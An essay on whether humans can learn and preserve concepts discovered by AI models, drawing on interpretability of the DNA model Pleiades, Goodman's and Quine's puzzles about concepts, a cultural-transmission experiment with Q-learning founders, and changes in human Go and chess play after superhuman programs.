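The best candidate for a new concept comes from Pleiades, a model of the chemical marks on human DNA. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* presented it as an accurate detector of Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. In 2026 the company Goodfire examined how Pleiades detected Alzheimer's from DNA fragments in blood, and found that it relied heavily on the fragments' lengths. Goodfire then built a much simpler classifier that used only those lengths. It would rank a random patient above a random healthy person 78% of the time. According to Goodfire's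 *Life Sciences*, the classifier also worked on an independent group of people. The company calls this the first major finding in natural science to come from analyzing how a model like Pleiades works.

The result at least partly meets Schut and colleagues' test for a concept, because people extracted a piece of knowledge from a model and used it for a task without the rest of the model. Biologists could already measure fragment length, but they didn't know about its connection to this disease. Schut and colleagues count new connections between existing concepts as machine-only knowledge, and by that standard Pleiades supplied some. The example is modest, closer to learning a new use for a familiar measurement than to learning a basic concept such as depth. Biologists would benefit more if they could find out why the fragments differ in length, because an explanation might also help them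 decide what else to measure.

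## How shared history and culture affect the adoption of machine concepts

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts did so from only a few positions, with no names or explanations. Any small set of examples fits many concepts, yet people usually settle on the same one, and philosophers disagree about why. If a shared past is the reason, people may misread a concept from a machine with a different past, however good the examples are.

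### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem with an invented word. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, say the start of 2040, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every green emerald examined so far is therefore also grue, so these observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined in 2041 will be green, while the second predicts that it will be blue.

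Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words a speaker starts with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, this was Goodman's answer to the objection that "grue" mentions a date and respectable concepts don't. Let "bleen" mean the reverse of "grue", so that something is bleen if it is blue and someone examines it before 2040, or if it is green and no one does. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before 2040, and bleen otherwise", so for them "green" would be the word that mentions a date.

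Goodman's own solution relies on history. People have made many predictions using "green", or other words for the same things, and hardly any using "grue", so he called "green" better entrenched. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, he chose the one with the better-entrenched predicates. A new predicate can also inherit some entrenchment from the older one it derives from.

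The usual complaint about Goodman's theory is that it describes a habit without explaining why the habit works. Goodman thought no deeper justification was possible. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, an article Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, uses counterexamples to argue that the theory doesn't solve his puzzle. The philosopher David Lewis instead looked for the answer in the world. On his view, green things are all of a kind in a way that grue things are not, so "green" picks out a more natural property. But Lewis treated naturalness as a basic fact, which leaves no independent way to check whether a property has it.

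If only past use favours "green", a learner without human history has no reason to prefer it, but if green is a natural property, the learner may well find it unaided. AlphaZero's human-like chess concepts suggest that past use isn't the only thing that favours human concepts, at least in chess.

Entrenchment may still matter a lot when people learn from a machine. Suppose four chess positions fit both AlphaZero's concept and an idea a player has used for years. By Goodman's rule, the player will choose the familiar idea. More positions that fit both won't help. The player needs a position where the two ideas lead to different moves and the outcome shows which is better.

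### Translating an unfamiliar word

W. V. O. Quine raised a similar problem about translation. A linguist meets a man whose language is completely unknown to her. A rabbit runs past and he says "gavagai". She guesses that it means "rabbit", and he agrees whenever she says the word in front of another rabbit. But his answers fit "attached rabbit parts" and "brief stage in a rabbit's life" equally well, because both are present wherever there is a rabbit.

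The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes seems to rule out "rabbit part" as the meaning of "gavagai". Quine replied that it does so only if she has translated "is the same as" correctly. If the phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", a speaker who was talking about parts would also say yes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, philosophers still disagree about whether a cleverer series of questions could settle what the word means.

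Quine thought that there was no fact about which translation was correct, so even unlimited evidence would not reveal one. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence leaves rival theories open in every science, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation is different because rival translations would remain even after someone had settled on a complete theory of the physical world. This reply is convincing only if observable behaviour contains all the facts about meaning, as Quine believed. Lewis's idea of naturalness offers another way to avoid Quine's conclusion, since being a rabbit is a more natural property than being an attached rabbit part. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents gives conditions under which one learner's concept must be recoverable from another's.

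Even Quine accepted that translation works in practice. The linguist in his thought experiment translates an unfamiliar word as "rabbit" because she assumes that the speaker sees the world much as she does. This assumption makes conversation easier, and it is a good one to make about another person. If the concept were one only a machine had, the same assumption could lead her to substitute the nearest human concept.

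### Whose concepts count as human

People also differ from one another in how they group what they see. Russian speakers separate two colours that English speakers both call blue, and even people who share a language often disagree about which of three pictures is the odd one out. Gurkan and Suchow (2022) object in *Cultural Alignment of Machine-Vision Representations* that computer models of human judgment often overlook differences between individuals and between groups.

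Suppose ten people rate, on a scale from 1 to 9, how trustworthy a face looks. Five from one community give it an 8, and five from another give it a 2. A model that predicts the average of 5 matches no one's rating. This problem is especially clear with first impressions, because how trustworthy a face looks depends on the viewer.

Gurkan and Suchow extended Cultural Consensus Theory, a statistical method that infers a group's shared answers from the pattern of agreement among its members. They added a pretrained vision network and adjusted it to fit the group's consensus, using a large set of people's first impressions of others. They report a robust mapping between the network's representations and the culturally constructed human ones. With such a model, it is at least clear whose judgments are represented, but someone still has to choose the group, and the consensus leaves out the views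 of members who disagree.

Some ways of forming concepts seem to be much more widely shared. In *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data*, Pitt, Leib and colleagues (2026) gave people of different ages and cultures a few examples of an unfamiliar pattern and asked them to extend it to new symbols and lengths. The answers tended to share the examples' abstract structure. Computer models of the answers suggested that people, even children without formal schooling, had worked out a rule instead of relying on simple associations.

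If that result holds generally, people almost anywhere might be able to learn a machine concept that amounts to a simple rule, but not necessarily one that depends on local categories, such as who looks trustworthy. This is only a guess, because Pitt and colleagues didn't teach anyone a machine's concept.

### A strategy that outlived the machines

To adopt a machine's idea, people must learn it and keep using it after the machine is gone. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, using 1,155 people and a game in which the natural way to play is a mistake.

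A player makes ten moves through a network of 12 points. Each link between points is worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400, and the player sees the links out of a point only on reaching it. The 400-point links always lie beyond at least three links that cost 50. A cautious player who goes back and forth along 200-point links can earn up to 2,000. A player who accepts three losses first can earn up to

$$3 \times (-50) + 7 \times 400 = 2{,}650.$$

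The machine players learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. It estimates the value of a link as the link's own reward $r$ plus the value of the best link that can follow it:

$$Q(\text{link}) = r + 0.99\,\max Q(\text{next link}).$$

The factor of 0.99 slightly discounts later rewards. Without it, seven moves along 400-point links are worth 2,800 points, so the losing link just before them is worth 2,750, the one before that 2,700 and the first 2,650, which is more than a cautious start can earn. The program first has to find the 400-point links by chance, and early in training it played cautiously, as the first human players did. But it practised on 1,000 networks in about five minutes, while they practised on six.

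Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half of the populations were entirely human. In the other half, three of the eight players in the first generation were trained machines, and all later players were human. Each player after the first generation saw the average scores of five randomly drawn members of the previous generation and chose one to learn from. The player watched that person or machine solve four networks, copied the moves and tried each network alone. The player then solved four new networks for the next generation to watch.

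Players knew that some demonstrators might be machines, but not which ones. Of the 56 ways to draw five players from the founding eight, 55 include at least one of the three machines, so nearly everyone in the second generation could choose a machine, and 90% did. No player saw the same network in more than one trial, so memorising a route did not help.

Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the best strategy, and four others then learned it. In each of the 15 mixed populations, at least one person in the second generation learned it, and nine of those populations still had it at the end.

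| | Human-only populations | Mixed populations |
|---|---|---|
| Someone used the best strategy in the last generation | 1 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Later players who stated it before watching a demonstrator | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Later players who stated it afterwards | 1.9% | 39.8% |

A population counted as having kept the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, so most of its members might not have been using it. The average advantage of the mixed populations also shrank, from about 405 points in the second generation to 229 in the last. By then every player in them had learned indirectly from a machine, through a chain of earlier players, but the strategy had still disappeared in six populations.

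Between 30% and 50% of people in each later generation of the mixed populations could describe the strategy. One wrote, "Take a loss for the first three moves". The researchers didn't pass these descriptions on, so people must have worked the rule out from the moves. A few people in the human-only founding groups wrote something similar, such as "you have to reduce some points to gain some", but they didn't know how to apply this general idea and still scored well below 2,000.

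More practice probably wouldn't have helped the human-only groups much. Over their six practice networks, people in the founding generations became more reluctant to accept losses. One participant wrote, "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all."

### Hard to find, easy to pass on, visibly better

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's strategy can change what people do only if it is hard for people to discover, easy for them to learn and pass on, and recognisably better than the alternatives. In their pilot experiments, people found the simple strategies without help, and they couldn't learn or pass on strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves. The researchers therefore tuned the final game somewhat to avoid both problems. Their experiment shows that people can adopt a machine's strategy, but not how often real discoveries will meet these conditions.

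The team explored the conditions further in a simulation with 20 generations of 20 agents. If an agent makes $k$ attempts, aims a share $q$ of them at the best strategy, and succeeds in each of those with probability $d$, its chance of finding the strategy is

$$1 - (1 - qd)^k.$$

Each simulated human made ten attempts and aimed 1% of them, on average, at the best strategy. If $d$ is 0.001, each human has a 0.01% chance of finding it, and the chance that at least one of 400 humans finds it is about 4%. A machine that makes 1,000 attempts and aims half of them at the best strategy has a 39% chance, and five such machines have a 92% chance. A machine can therefore find things that people miss because it tries more often, is less biased about what to try, or both.

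Passing the strategy on is a separate problem, and even a valuable discovery can disappear within a generation or two. To illustrate with the experiment's numbers, suppose one player in a generation of eight uses the best strategy, and everyone who sees that player's score chooses to learn from them. Each learner has a five in eight chance of seeing the score. If half of those who see it then learn the strategy, there is about a 5% chance that nobody in the next generation has it. If only one in ten learns it, that chance is about 60%.

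People also need to see that the strategy is better. About 87% of participants chose the highest-scoring demonstrator available. When the simulated agents paid less attention to scores, or the scores were noisier, the best strategy didn't spread or last. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI-Driven Cultural Evolution*, people imitated an AI's unintuitive solutions, but later learners didn't adopt them. The new experiment let people choose whom to learn from, which may explain why the strategy lasted longer, but the team didn't test the new game without that choice.

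Goodman's rule favours the familiar hypothesis over its rival only when the evidence doesn't distinguish between them. A published score distinguishes between them immediately, as a decisive chess position would. Machine concepts should therefore spread less easily in fields where nobody scores results, or where the benefit takes years to appear.

### One culture and one simple rule

The experiment did not vary culture. All participants were proficient in English and lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, so the results can't show whether people elsewhere would have learned the strategy as readily. The experiment also hid which demonstrators were machines, so it excluded any trust or distrust people may feel toward advice they know comes from an AI, which could differ between societies.

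The strategy was also simple: keep taking losses until the large rewards appear. Anyone who has saved money or studied for an exam already knows that a sacrifice now can bring a larger benefit later. The participants learned that this familiar idea applied to an unfamiliar game. They did more than copy the strategy, since they understood it well enough to use it on new networks. But the experiment provides little evidence about concepts that don't build on anything people already know.

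No one had to learn when the rule fails either, because the researchers removed the roughly 9% of networks in which a simple cautious strategy beat one that sought out losses. A person who took three losses in every game, regardless of the options available, would have looked like an expert. The grandmaster study also did not require anyone to learn when a rule fails.

### Better moves in Go

Go provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Lucas Baker and Fan Hui wrote in DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* (2017) that AlphaGo had inspired players of all levels to try new moves and re-evaluate centuries of inherited knowledge. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how much professional play had changed. The study used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to evaluate 5.8 million moves from 1950 to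 2021 by comparing each with the program's own choice.

The quality of Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose quickly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. For each game, the team also found the first move that produced a sequence nobody in the records had played before. This move should come later as records accumulate, but after AlphaGo it began to come earlier.

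These new moves also got better. Novel moves had scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality index. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.09 points, because novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. They removed the human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, and the rest still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21. Replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would have ended.

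Together these tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they don't show that players learned the concepts behind the programs' moves. A player could have memorised a program's second choice, for example, or picked up many small local patterns. Players may also have studied harder, as Lee Sedol said AlphaGo made him realise he needed to. These explanations are hard to separate because there was no comparison group of professionals who didn't use the programs.

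People have clearly not absorbed all the knowledge in the programs. No human has reached a rating of 3,900 on the Elo scale for Go, while AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, reached 5,185. At that gap, a person could expect to win about one even game in 1,600. A small head start makes the contest closer. In a match that Lantz describes in *go lives*, the top player Shin Jinseo played KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move. He lost the first game and won the second and third.

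### How alien the machine's moves were

The change looks smaller when viewed over a longer period. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves. Players used only 256 of the 16,902 possible pairs of moves, and eight pairs account for 90% of the games.

Beheim measured the variety of openings by the effective number in use,

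$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of games with opening $i$. Two equally popular openings give $D = 2$. If one has 90% of the games and the other 10%, $D$ is only about 1.4. It would still be 1.4 if the two swapped places the next year, so Beheim also measured how far the mix of openings differed from one period to the next.

That second measure rose sharply in 2018 and has since returned to its level before AlphaGo. Beheim concludes that AI caused only a modest and short-lived disruption. The openings themselves support this conclusion better than the measure does, because the measure would also have fallen if players had kept the new openings and stopped experimenting. The main families of openings are the ones players had established during the 20th century, and a map of games based on their first 50 moves shows no new clusters after AlphaGo. In the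 1930s, young professionals such as Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen led far more radical experiments.

This is compatible with what Shin and colleagues found, because players can make better and more original choices within a familiar family of openings.

Beheim argues that AlphaGo's play would have looked totally alien to Go players of the feudal era and revolutionary to those of 1916, but was not necessarily revolutionary to those of 2016. Nobody can test how the earlier players would have reacted, but the comparison is persuasive because how strange a machine's idea seems depends partly on what people have already tried. By 2016, professionals had been experimenting for a century. A machine concept that one generation could not learn might therefore only mildly surprise a later one.

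Players' choices also depended on local rules and reputations. Chinese players in the 17th century began with four stones in fixed positions. Japanese players had abandoned that rule, and favoured a different set of openings for hundreds of years. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the most admired players of the century, criticised the eighth move of one popular sequence. The move had a respectable record of wins, but professionals soon stopped playing it. An idea with a visible advantage may still fall out of use if someone with enough prestige rejects it.

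Brinkmann and colleagues expect large populations to keep a difficult discovery from being lost, because more people can learn it and demonstrate it again. But Beheim found that openings were most varied when players belonged to many small groups, and that the largest player populations had some of the least varied openings on record. A large, well-connected community may preserve the strategy it considers best but tend to lose the alternatives.

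Players can also have good reasons not to adopt a winning idea. Go programs are built only to win, without regard to elegance, excitement or how tiring a line is to play. Brinkmann and colleagues likewise point out that people may have avoided some strategies for ethical or social reasons, in which case those strategies are not worth adopting when a machine rediscovers them.

### Chess after AlphaZero

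Chess players had a similar experience earlier. Beheim cites research showing that human skill rose noticeably after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, especially among young players. The later engines Stockfish and AlphaZero had no clear disruptive effect, and chess openings have changed only gradually.

AlphaZero gave people less to adopt in chess openings than one might expect, because it came to prefer many of the same first moves as people, in roughly the same proportions. Programs that taught themselves Go also ended up playing much as people do in the opening. This suggests that centuries of human trial and error had found openings that are strong under the rules of the game, not just traditional. It doesn't show that the people and the programs chose those moves for the same reasons.

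### Adopting a result without its concept

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, makes far better predictions than people could unaided. But Brinkmann and colleagues note that these predictions have not yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold. They classify AlphaFold's discoveries as ones that people can neither learn nor preserve.

That may be too strong. They use AlphaFold as an illustration and did not try to teach anyone what it has learned. Goodfire's work on Pleiades shows that people can sometimes extract usable knowledge from a model that had given them only predictions. AlphaFold may contain similar knowledge that nobody has extracted yet, or its success may depend on too many small regularities for a person to hold in mind.

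People can adopt a machine's result without adopting its concept. A biologist who looks up a predicted protein shape has adopted a result, as has a Go player who memorises a program's reply to a particular move. Adopting the concept would mean knowing when the same idea applies to other proteins or positions and when it doesn't. Results can spread quickly because they are easy to use, but they may leave people dependent on the machine for the next case.

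Go and chess programs are still available as tutors, so even the long improvement in human play doesn't show what would survive without them. Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment, though simple, is better evidence because machines took part only in the founding generation. The researchers also mention the risk that AI systems, if they increasingly learn from one another's output, will pass on strategies that people can't understand, and that human and machine cultures will diverge.

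Mathematics would be a good place to study the difference between adopting a result and adopting a concept. Once a computer has checked a proof, mathematicians can rely on the theorem without understanding why it is true. If they had also adopted the idea behind the proof, they should be able to explain it to students, recognise problems where it fails and use it to prove other theorems without the system that found it.
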